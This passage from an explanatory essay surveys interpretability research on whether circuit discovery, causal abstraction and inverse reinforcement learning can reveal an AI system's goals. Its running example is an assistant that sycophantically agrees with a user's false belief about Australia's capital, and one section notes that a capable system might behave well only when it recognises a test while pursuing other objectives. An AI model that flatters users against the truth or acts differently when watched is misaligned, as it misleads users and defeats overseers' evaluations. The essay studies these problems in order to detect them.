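Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a 10,000-edge circuit contained all of a 10-edge one, the two would share only 0.1% of their combined edges. The early-layer circuits were also mostly large and the late-layer ones mostly small. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the share of conflicting pairs fell to 27.5%, against 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. Leaving size out of the statement as well barely changed the share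 (27.1%). Holding constant the measure of success, the most influential of the analyst's choices, still left 59.4% of pairs in conflict.

So the searches find something real, but an analyst could not rely on a colleague reaching the same conclusion. The equal-size average slightly understates the disagreement among smaller circuits, because it includes those with 5,000 edges or more, which all led to the same statement. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs conflicted. Mahale studied only one model and one task, and as of August 2026 had planned a replication on a second model but not run it.

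### Different circuits, one computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached a more reassuring conclusion by studying copying. The model reads a series of unrelated words, then some filler, then the start of the series again, and has to supply the word that came next the first time. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, changing how common the words were while keeping the search method and its settings fixed for each model.

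The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but in the largest model, repeating the search with a fresh sample from the same frequency band changed the circuit nearly as much. Circuits from different bands shared 36.6% of their combined edges on average, compared with 38.5% for circuits from the same band.

To test whether the differing edges had different functions, the researchers added the edges that appeared in only one band's circuit to the edges common to all conditions, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on words from other bands was 81 to 97% as large as the gain on words from the edges' own band, whereas specialised edges would have helped mainly with their own band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixture) performed almost exactly as well as a full circuit.

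Makou and colleagues also replaced a model's internal state at the end of one prompt with its state at the end of a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, usually one near the end of the network. By then the state largely contains the answer, regardless of how the model computed it.

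The transfer test is more convincing because the researchers showed that it can detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised table. By switching off components, they confirmed that six of these networks used different parts for the two rules. In those six, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. In the Pythia models, transfer was again high, at 94 to 99%, on a second task, subject-verb agreement.

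### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale concluded that the searches in GPT-2 had not merely sampled interchangeable circuits, after testing whether two circuits got the same individual prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected from overall accuracy alone, with 0 meaning no agreement beyond chance and 1 meaning complete agreement.

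The low kappa between Mahale's circuits is weak evidence that circuits which perform the task well do so in different ways. The least accurate circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, which is what guessing between the two names would achieve, and two circuits that guessed independently would also have a kappa near zero. The most accurate circuits were right on about 95% of prompts. Their kappa is low because they made their few errors on different prompts, but those errors may come from the removal of other parts of the network during the search.

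The two studies hardly differ in their comparisons of individual prompts, although Makou and colleagues' figure of 78 to 93% agreement sounds like the opposite result. Their circuits in the four larger models were right between 88% and 96% of the time on average, and circuits that accurate agree often even if their errors are unrelated. For example, two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 82% of prompts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

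The two studies compared different circuits. Mahale varied the method and kept many circuits that could barely do the task. Makou and colleagues varied the words, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Only Makou and colleagues tested whether parts of one circuit could do the work of another.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used Mahale's model and task but looked for circuits that performed well. By penalising overlap during the search, they found two circuits that shared only 4.1% of their combined edges and both answered every prompt correctly. In a further test without that penalty, twenty searches from different random starts produced circuits with only 20 edges common to all of them, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one. Circuits can therefore overlap as little as Mahale's did and still give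 identical answers.

Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three edges that was right 86.7% of the time by itself. Removing any one of these edges from the full model had almost no effect, which they take as evidence that no part is indispensable. But removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%, so the model depends on the three edges as a group.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several distinct mechanisms for one task, whereas Makou and colleagues conclude that their models use one mechanism for copying. Part of this disagreement is over the word "mechanism". Chen and colleagues count mechanisms by their edges, and Makou and colleagues by whether the parts are interchangeable. Makou and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their models contain several independent routes or a single route that a search can trim in many ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic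 Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes another approach, estimating whether two models share an interpretation without first finding one.

For a question about goals, it makes more sense to compare circuits by what they compute. Whether the assistant aims to please doesn't depend on which heads carry the user's opinion to the answer. Agreeing on the computation would not settle the teams' dispute either, because they already agree on how the opinion biases the answer.

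### What the parts carry

A claim about a goal also needs evidence that the parts carry the right content, and the usual tests can miss whether they do. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held on new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions hardly changed the answers. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they could not have carried the information about which city to name.

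In a second experiment, the questions needed two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Replacing 12 neurons' values with those from the simpler question about the country often made the model answer "France" instead of "Paris". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Among the questions where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between these groups after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. If it holds, rival circuits will be most common on prompts where the assistant is split between Canberra and Sydney,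 which the two teams most want to explain.

Circuits also vary with the wording of the prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a search method that finds more consistent circuits across new samples of the same kind of prompt, but the circuits still changed when they changed the sentence template. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group shared almost no edges with those from the other. Training models to use fewer connections did not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues argue that it may be infeasible to find one circuit that covers a whole task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

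A value such as pleasing the user is supposed to affect responses to a much wider range of prompts than subject–verb agreement does. The assistant's sycophancy involves different heads when a user states an opinion than when the user only asks "Are you sure?". A developer who found the circuit for one of these behaviors could not assume that it explained the other, let alone that it was the assistant's general aim.

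## Can causal experiments show which algorithm a network runs?

Researchers can find the circuit behind a behaviour without knowing what procedure the circuit carries out. To test whether it carries out a proposed algorithm, they can use interchange interventions, making matching changes to the network and the algorithm and checking whether their outputs still agree. This requires translating the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and with no limits on the translation, almost any algorithm passes the test. Philosophers met this problem decades ago, when they asked what makes it true that an object is running a program.

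### Can a wall run a program?

*Computation in Context* (2024) discusses the simplest account of what it takes for an object to run a program, called the simple mapping account. It requires only a translation from the object's physical states into program states under which the steps match. If the program goes from state A to state B, the object must go from a physical state that translates as A to one that translates as B.

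A simple traffic-light program goes from green to amber to red and back to green. The molecules in a wall are always moving, so over four seconds the wall passes through four different physical states. We can label the first and fourth "green", the second "amber" and the third "red". On the simple account, the wall has then run the traffic-light program, and with other labels it would have run a different one. As the philosopher Oron Shagrir recounts, Hilary Putnam proved in 1988 that this holds for every ordinary physical system and every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states). Putnam concluded that having a mind cannot consist in running the right program, since everything runs every program. John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him, in a 1992 book and in the lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2002).

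Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that running a program takes much more than this. A program also determines what would have happened from other starting states, but the labels on the wall cover only the four seconds that occurred. Chalmers showed that this requirement is not enough by itself, because an object could meet it by using a dial with one position for each way the program could have run. His own account, in *On implementing a computation* (1994), requires the causal structure of the system to mirror the formal structure of the computation. The program's state is a list of components. Each component needs its own part of the system, and the parts have to affect one another as the components do, a condition that hardly any wall would meet.

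Chalmers's conditions make it a substantial claim that a system runs a given program, but they don't guarantee that it runs only one. Shagrir argues that some systems would still run several complex automata at once. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the simple case of a device that counts as an AND gate or an OR gate depending on what uses its output. Such a device might output a high voltage only when both input voltages are high. It is an AND gate if high means 1, but an OR gate if high means 0, because the output is then 1 whenever either input is 1.

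Researchers studying a neural network don't usually have this freedom, because they fix the meaning of the inputs and outputs in advance. They still have to choose how to interpret the network's internal states.

### Matching a circuit to a network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a network, because we have all its weights. But we lack a simpler description that is still true of it. Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to make Chalmers's requirement precise.

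Their main example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. It has two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A simple circuit solves it in two steps. Let A₁ to A₄ be the four objects, each coded as 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 (yes) if B₁ = B₂.

The same paper describes a small hand-built network for this task. Its first four neurons compute

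max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The first two neurons are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so we can translate "the first two neurons are equal" as B₁ = 1, and treat the other two neurons and B₂ in the same way. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, only the second pair matches, so the network answers no. On the input 1, 1, 1, 1, the first two neurons are both zero. If we set them to zero while the network processes 1, 0, 1, 1, its answer changes to yes. Making the corresponding change in the circuit, setting B₁ to 1, also changes the circuit's answer to yes.

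The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if they agree in this way under every such change:

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(A, ω(i))

N is the network, A is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates i into an intervention on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the algorithm.

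Trained networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of test interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a useless translation between network and algorithm scores about 50%.

Training also rarely gives each variable its own neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that had learned the puzzle by itself, in which researchers found no sets of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂. They did find a match after rotating the activation space, with each variable corresponding to some of the new coordinates. Researchers look for such rotations with distributed alignment search. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the basic step, which is to rotate the activations from two inputs, swap some coordinates from one into the other, rotate back, and let the network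 continue. If φ is the alignment map (here a rotation) and h₁ and h₂ are the two activations, the network continues from

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h₁), φ(h₂)))

The search adjusts φ to make the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Because the search uses the algorithm's answers, a sufficiently powerful φ might pass the test by learning those answers itself.

### The same circuit with different parts

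A reversible change of variables can also make one circuit look like another. Geiger and colleagues give a second circuit for the puzzle:

| | Original circuit | Recarved circuit |
|---|---|---|
| First intermediate variable | B₁: does the first pair match? | D₁: does the first pair match? |
| Second intermediate variable | B₂: does the second pair match? | D₂: are both pairs matched or both mismatched? |
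| Output | 1 if B₁ = B₂ | Copy of D₂ |

B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂, so we can work out the state of either circuit from the state of the other. But the recarved circuit solves the whole puzzle in one step, at D₂, and never uses D₁. To imitate setting B₁ to 1, a researcher has to fix D₁ at 1 and also rebuild D₂ so that it no longer depends on the first pair and is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. This always gives the right output, but it seems closer to building the original circuit than to finding it in the recarved one.

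*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is.

### Any algorithm for the task will fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how much an unrestricted translation can do. If the alignment map may be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

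- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
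- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those that build on earlier interventions, but not arbitrary changes to the activations. It is also limited by its last assumption, that the algorithm gives the same answers as the network. "Aims to please" and "aims to be accurate" could both match the assistant perfectly on prompts where they imply the same answers, but the theorem doesn't show that both would match on prompts where they imply different answers.

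The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Only countably many activations ever occur, but there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each activation new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify it. Since no layer loses information about the input, each coordinate also identifies the input and therefore determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

When a researcher swaps some coordinates between two inputs, the result is usually a mixture of serial numbers that no input produces. The map has to turn this mixture back into an activation, and so far nothing determines which one. A whole region of activations leads to each answer, and some activations in that region are always unused. So the map can send the mixture to an unused activation that leads to the answer the algorithm gives. If it does this for every mixture, the network matches the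 algorithm perfectly. But the map is then a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network does little more than read them out. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A map that exists in a proof may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps, using reversible neural networks instead of rotations. They began with a small network that solved the same-or-different puzzle almost perfectly. With rotations, the match with the two-step circuit was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seems to show where the network stops keeping the two comparisons separate. With the more powerful reversible networks, the match was almost perfect in every layer, so there was no longer a drop to suggest where that happens.

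They then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps still reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80%. An untrained network can't solve the puzzle, so it is not running an algorithm that solves it. The high score must come from the map, which uses information about the input that the random layers preserve. A researcher who got 80% from a trained network might well have taken it as evidence that the network had learned the algorithm. The theorem does not cover this case, because an untrained network violates the fifth assumption.

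Sutter and colleagues got more extreme results with language models. They used the same task as Mahale, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Their algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses the recipient accordingly. In the main experiment, it matched randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested with 100% accuracy.

Some searches did fail. The score for an algorithm that begins by storing the first object in the puzzle stayed at about 50% even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps were still too small. So researchers can't yet match every algorithm to every network in practice, but a high score from an unrestricted map is not good evidence of which algorithm a network runs.

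### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to go back to rotations or other linear maps. This makes sense because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use information that a linear map can extract from the previous layer.

Sutter and colleagues also have evidence in favour of this remedy, from networks whose algorithm they knew because they had trained it in. Let P, Q and R be three comparisons between objects. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained some networks to use the first formula and others to use the second, then tested both formulas on each:

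| Formula trained into the network | Linear maps: match with this formula | Linear maps: match with the other formula | Non-linear maps: match with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Perfect | About 75% | Almost perfect |
| Q and (P or R) | Perfect | About 65% | Perfect |

Only the linear maps could identify the right formula. This is encouraging, because behaviour alone could never have distinguished the two formulas. But the training had assigned each intermediate step to particular neurons, which makes the steps easy to find with linear maps. Other networks may store some things differently. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences of symbols in onion-like layers that no linear map can separate, though they knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues add that it is somewhat circular to test how networks store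 information with a method that already assumes an answer.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also produce false matches, using a rule that no competent language model follows. The rule gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Suppose a network has one number, g, that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but affects nothing. Another number, n, controls the verb. The network writes "are" only if n is positive, and n is −1 for both sentences. Let the alignment map use the coordinates u = g and v = n − g. For "man", u is −1 and v is 0, and for "woman", u is 1. If we swap the woman's u into the man's sentence and convert back to the original numbers, n is v + u = 1, and the network writes "are". The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb, although the network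 never uses gender for this.

The researchers found such a map in Pythia 1B, and it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They call the result a parasite feature. A case in Llama 3.1 8B is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and the hypothesis that the model does this too came from an established benchmark. The researchers found two dimensions that appeared to hold the carried one, and changing them altered the tens digit as expected. But when they removed both dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% with them intact. This is strong evidence that the model does not use those dimensions to add, but it is not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

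Restricting the analysis to linear maps makes the answer depend partly on the investigators if they chose those maps only for convenience. But if they use linear maps because they think later layers read their inputs linearly, the restriction is a claim about the network, and they can be wrong about it. The false matches don't show that the algorithm is indeterminate, since a further experiment showed that the match in Llama was false.

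### Simpler maps and new inputs

Researchers could also allow non-linear maps but limit their complexity, so that the map cannot itself perform the computation credited to the network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set the limit. Researchers never settled the same question about probes, which are small models that predict a property from a network's activations.

A map's complexity can be informative even without a fixed limit. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map matched the ABAB algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, including before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. This suggests that the model gradually came to store the relevant information in a more accessible form. Similarly, if one algorithm needed a simpler map than its rival at every level of accuracy, investigators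 could prefer that algorithm without agreeing on a limit. They would still have to agree on how to measure complexity, because a different measure might reverse the order.

A third reply is that the match has to hold on new inputs, because a lookup table is useless for cases it doesn't contain. In the main experiment with language models, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not appeared in training, the match with the untrained model collapsed. The trained model still matched perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one. Unlike the original test, this one therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

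How much the new inputs differ from the training data matters, though. The scores of over 80% for random networks on the puzzle and the almost perfect scores for both formulas about P, Q and R also came from examples that the maps had not seen, but these were fresh samples of the same kind as the training data. Investigators have to decide how far beyond such data to test, and the hypothesis can guide them because it implies where it should hold. For example, an algorithm for finding the recipient of a gift should work whatever the people's names are.

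### Can the algorithm predict anything?

Geiger and colleagues accept that, with no limits on the map, a network runs every algorithm that the theorem covers. They think the notion of running an algorithm still has some value, because each match provides instructions for controlling the network through the algorithm's variables. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we cared only about one fixed network on one fixed list of inputs. But we nearly always want to know what a system will do in cases we haven't observed, or after more training. A true claim that a network runs an algorithm may not help us predict this, and they consider it a poor explanation when it doesn't.

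Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child uses the two-step circuit, we can predict success with shapes and arrows too, provided that the child can tell up from down and the arrows enter the procedure at the right place. A match that depends on a contrived translation doesn't support this prediction, because nothing in the child's own workings would send the arrows to that place. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables inside language models and could then predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task, including some where other prediction methods might fail.

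This goes further than asking for a match on new inputs. A match shows that the algorithm and the network respond alike when someone intervenes on both, while predicting means stating in advance what the network will do when left alone. Investigators choose which predictions they care about, and Geiger and colleagues accept that what makes a good explanation depends partly on investigators' interests. Geiger and colleagues also expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. But whether a prediction comes true does not depend on anyone's interests. Prediction cannot guarantee that only one algorithm will succeed, because two might predict equally well everything that anyone thinks to check.

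### A mistake requires a less exact algorithm

If parts of a network are to represent anything, the algorithm that matches the network most exactly isn't necessarily the best one, as Geiger and colleagues explain. On the account they use, a part represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part could misrepresent the property.

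Suppose a network follows the two-step circuit on every input except one. On that input, a mismatched pair puts the network into the state that normally goes with a matched pair, and it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say the network has misrepresented the pair as matching. But we could also write a new algorithm that replaces B₂ with a variable whose rule includes this one exception. The new algorithm fits the network perfectly, and under it the network has made no mistake. We can do this for any error, so a system can misrepresent something only if some less exact algorithm has priority over the more exact ones.

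Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons to give the less exact algorithm priority. The larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would be a fact about the system. Or the less exact algorithm might be simpler and therefore more useful for prediction, in which case its priority would depend partly on the investigator's purposes.

The accuracy team needs a reason of this kind. The rule "give the true answer, unless the user has stated a different opinion, in which case often agree" fits the assistant better than "give the true answer", and under that rule answering "Sydney" doesn't count as a mistake. To say that the assistant tries to give the true answer and sometimes fails, the team has to prefer the less exact description. It can't justify that preference by citing a higher interchange-intervention accuracy, but it could support it with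 evidence that the assistant tends to correct itself when it notices that it has agreed with a falsehood.

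## Does behaviour determine what a system is after?

Perhaps the accuracy team should look at the assistant's choices instead of the network's workings, since we usually learn what people want by watching what they choose. Economists who use revealed preference theory assume that people choose rationally and infer their preferences from their choices. Machine learning researchers do something similar with agents of any kind, and they have proved a good deal about what can be inferred this way.

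### From choices to rewards

In this work, an agent moves through a series of states. In state s it takes an action a and arrives in a new state s′, with probabilities that depend on the environment. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each such step. A policy, π, gives the agent's action in every state, or the probability of each action. For an assistant, the state could be the text so far and the action the next word. The score for a whole run is

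G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An optimal policy makes the expected score as high as possible.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. Here the reward function represents what the agent wants, which need not be what its developers rewarded in training. The method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent chooses actions given its reward function. The simplest assumption is that the agent acts optimally. Another model, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally afterwards,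 and β sets how reliably it picks the best action.

Even an optimal agent's behaviour fits many reward functions. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some of these functions differ only in their units, because doubling every reward or adding 1 to each changes no decision. Others differ in what the agent values. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that some of these paths cross. Moving the walls can settle this. If x is now at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, then it values y.

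Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can recover the whole reward function, apart from its units, to any precision. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For every other state, the agent chooses whether to stay there or take a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches. A state that the agent values as much as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimates from observing a single environment are much less accurate. In simulated mazes where the top reward was 10, the largest error for any square averaged more than 5, even with the best single-maze method they tried.

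The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally for the same rewards in every environment, including the experimenter's, but a capable AI system might behave differently if it recognised a test. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems improve, because a system with other objectives may find it useful to appear helpful.

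### Different rewards, same best policy

Suppose a robot can reach an exit through room A or room B, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. We can change its rewards without changing its best route by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Let the potentials be 2 for the start, 20 for room A, and 0 for room B and the exit.

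| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 0 | 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 | 8 |
| A to exit | 10 | 0.5 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| Start to B | 4 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |
| B to exit | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

With the original rewards, the route through A scores 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the route through B scores 4. With the new rewards, the route through A scores 8 + 0.5 × (−10) = 3 and the route through B scores 2. Both scores fall by 2, the potential of the start, so A is still better by 1. The other potentials cancel because the robot gains each room's potential on entering and loses it on leaving. Yet the original rewards suggest a robot that wants to leave through A, while the new ones suggest a robot that likes getting into A and hates leaving it.

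This technique is called potential shaping. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent determines its reward function except for potential terms and one other kind of change. The other change alters the rewards for chance outcomes but keeps their average the same. If a machine gives coffee or tea with equal probability, an agent that values each at 1 will press its button exactly as often as one that values coffee at 2 and tea at 0. Rewards for outcomes that never happen can take any value, since they don't affect the average.

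Neither change affects how the reward function ranks policies in the environment where the observations were made, so the ambiguity is harmless to someone who only uses the inferred rewards there. An optimal policy gives less information, because it shows which actions are best but usually not how the other policies compare.

The ambiguity matters once the agent or its environment changes. If the robot becomes more patient, with a γ of 0.9, the original rewards give 9 for A and 4 for B, but the new ones give −1 for A and 2 for B, so the two robots now take different routes. If the machine starts giving only tea, one agent still has a reason to press the button and the other doesn't. Skalse and Abate prove that after even a slight change in the discount factor or in the environment's probabilities, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well will be as far apart as their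 measure of distance allows, which means they rank policies in opposite orders.

That is the worst case over all mathematically possible reward functions, and more experiments can rule many of them out. Amin and Singh get a much better result partly because they attach rewards only to states, which excludes nearly all potential terms. But if the grader and the user never disagreed in training, the result about outcomes that never happen applies directly to the model that may be pursuing its grader's judgment. This is underdetermination, since the rival reward functions could lead to different behaviour in a new situation.

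### When the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. People often don't fit the standard models of this. They seem to weight a reward t steps away by roughly 1/(1 + t) rather than by γᵗ, which can lead them to make a plan and then abandon it. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits one step after that give 30. Before joining, the agent values the plan to join and exercise at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it joins. Once it has joined, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home without exercising.

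These numbers don't make either preference the real one. Skalse and Abate note several ways to define the best policy for such an agent and prove that its behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough to identify that policy. The agent resembles Lewis's compulsive thief, whose desires are too confused for any description to fit perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer assumes nothing about the agent's rationality. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is a planner, a function that takes in a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. The observer knows the entire policy π, including what the agent would do in every possible state, and has to find a pair with p(R) = π. There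 are always several:

| Planner | Reward | Description of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| p, which plans fairly well with some biases | R | It wants R and sometimes fails to get it |
| −p, which does for any reward what p would do for its opposite | −R | It wants the opposite of R and plans perversely |
| A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do exactly what it does |
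| A planner that produces π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing and just acts |

The second pair works because two reversals cancel: (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Any reward function fits any policy if the planner is strange enough. More observations can't help identify the reward function, because the observer already knows everything about the agent's behaviour.

The dispute about the assistant has this form. The accuracy team proposes a reward for true answers and a planner distorted by users' opinions. The other team proposes a reward for pleasing people and a planner that works well. If the assistant gives a false answer that would please the user, the accuracy team can attribute the error to the planner too.

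### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually deal with absurd hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any pair that fits the policy, a short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", produces the policy. Given the policy, another short instruction produces the planner that ignores its reward. If c is the length of the longer instruction, then

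K(planner that ignores its reward, 0) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(p, R) + 2c

for every pair (p, R) that fits. So the agent that wants nothing is always among the simplest explanations, and a similar argument applies to the agent that wants to do exactly what it does.

They also argue that the intended pair is more complex than these because it has to separate preferences from biases and give the exact size of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect what people will pay, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary across cultures and even with how the question is asked, so the policy alone doesn't contain the information needed to tell preferences from biases. This part of the argument is a conjecture about humans. A network trained on a simple objective might have a simpler intended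 pair.

The argument about the perverse planner doesn't depend on that conjecture. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the two pairs are almost equally simple however complex the first one is. The result depends on the programming language, since a language could be designed to give the intended pair a very short name, but that would assume the answer. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the agent that wants nothing, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other odd pairs to pass.

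They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of them, because they often agree about what others want. For example, when a chess player loses, we assume she wanted to win and played badly, not that she wanted to lose and played well.

At least one such assumption is part of what we mean by a goal. If an agent has true beliefs and reliably brings about R, then −R isn't its goal. This rules out the perverse planner in simple cases, but not the agent that wants to do exactly what it does. It also doesn't settle whether the assistant's answer about Sydney comes from a bias or from a desire to please.

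### Looking inside the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof uses only the policy, so evidence about how the agent decides might replace some normative assumptions. They illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants the money and is relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his manner that he will.

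In this situation the two motives are opposites, and both fit what Alice does. But suppose we could read her decision procedure. If it calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that is above 50%, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls when that is below 50%, she wants Bob to win.

This only works if we know what the quantities in the procedure stand for, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. We can learn part of this by experiment, changing the cards and then Bob's manner to see which of them a number inside Alice depends on. Suppose the number falls when Bob looks confident, and Alice calls when it is low. If it represents her estimate of her own chance of winning, she is calling in order to lose. But if it represents her estimate of Bob's chance, and she takes his confidence as a sign of bluffing, she is calling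 in order to win. To tell which, we would need further evidence about her beliefs, such as what else she uses the number for.

The same applies to a network. If we found one part that predicts outcomes and another that picks actions by comparing those outcomes, that would be good evidence against the view that the network wants nothing and just acts. If the assistant estimated how pleased a user would be with each answer and chose its answer on that basis, that would support the second team. The sycophancy experiments are less helpful because they don't show whether the network treats the user's opinion as information about the world or about the user's wishes.

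### Can we measure how goal-directed a system is?

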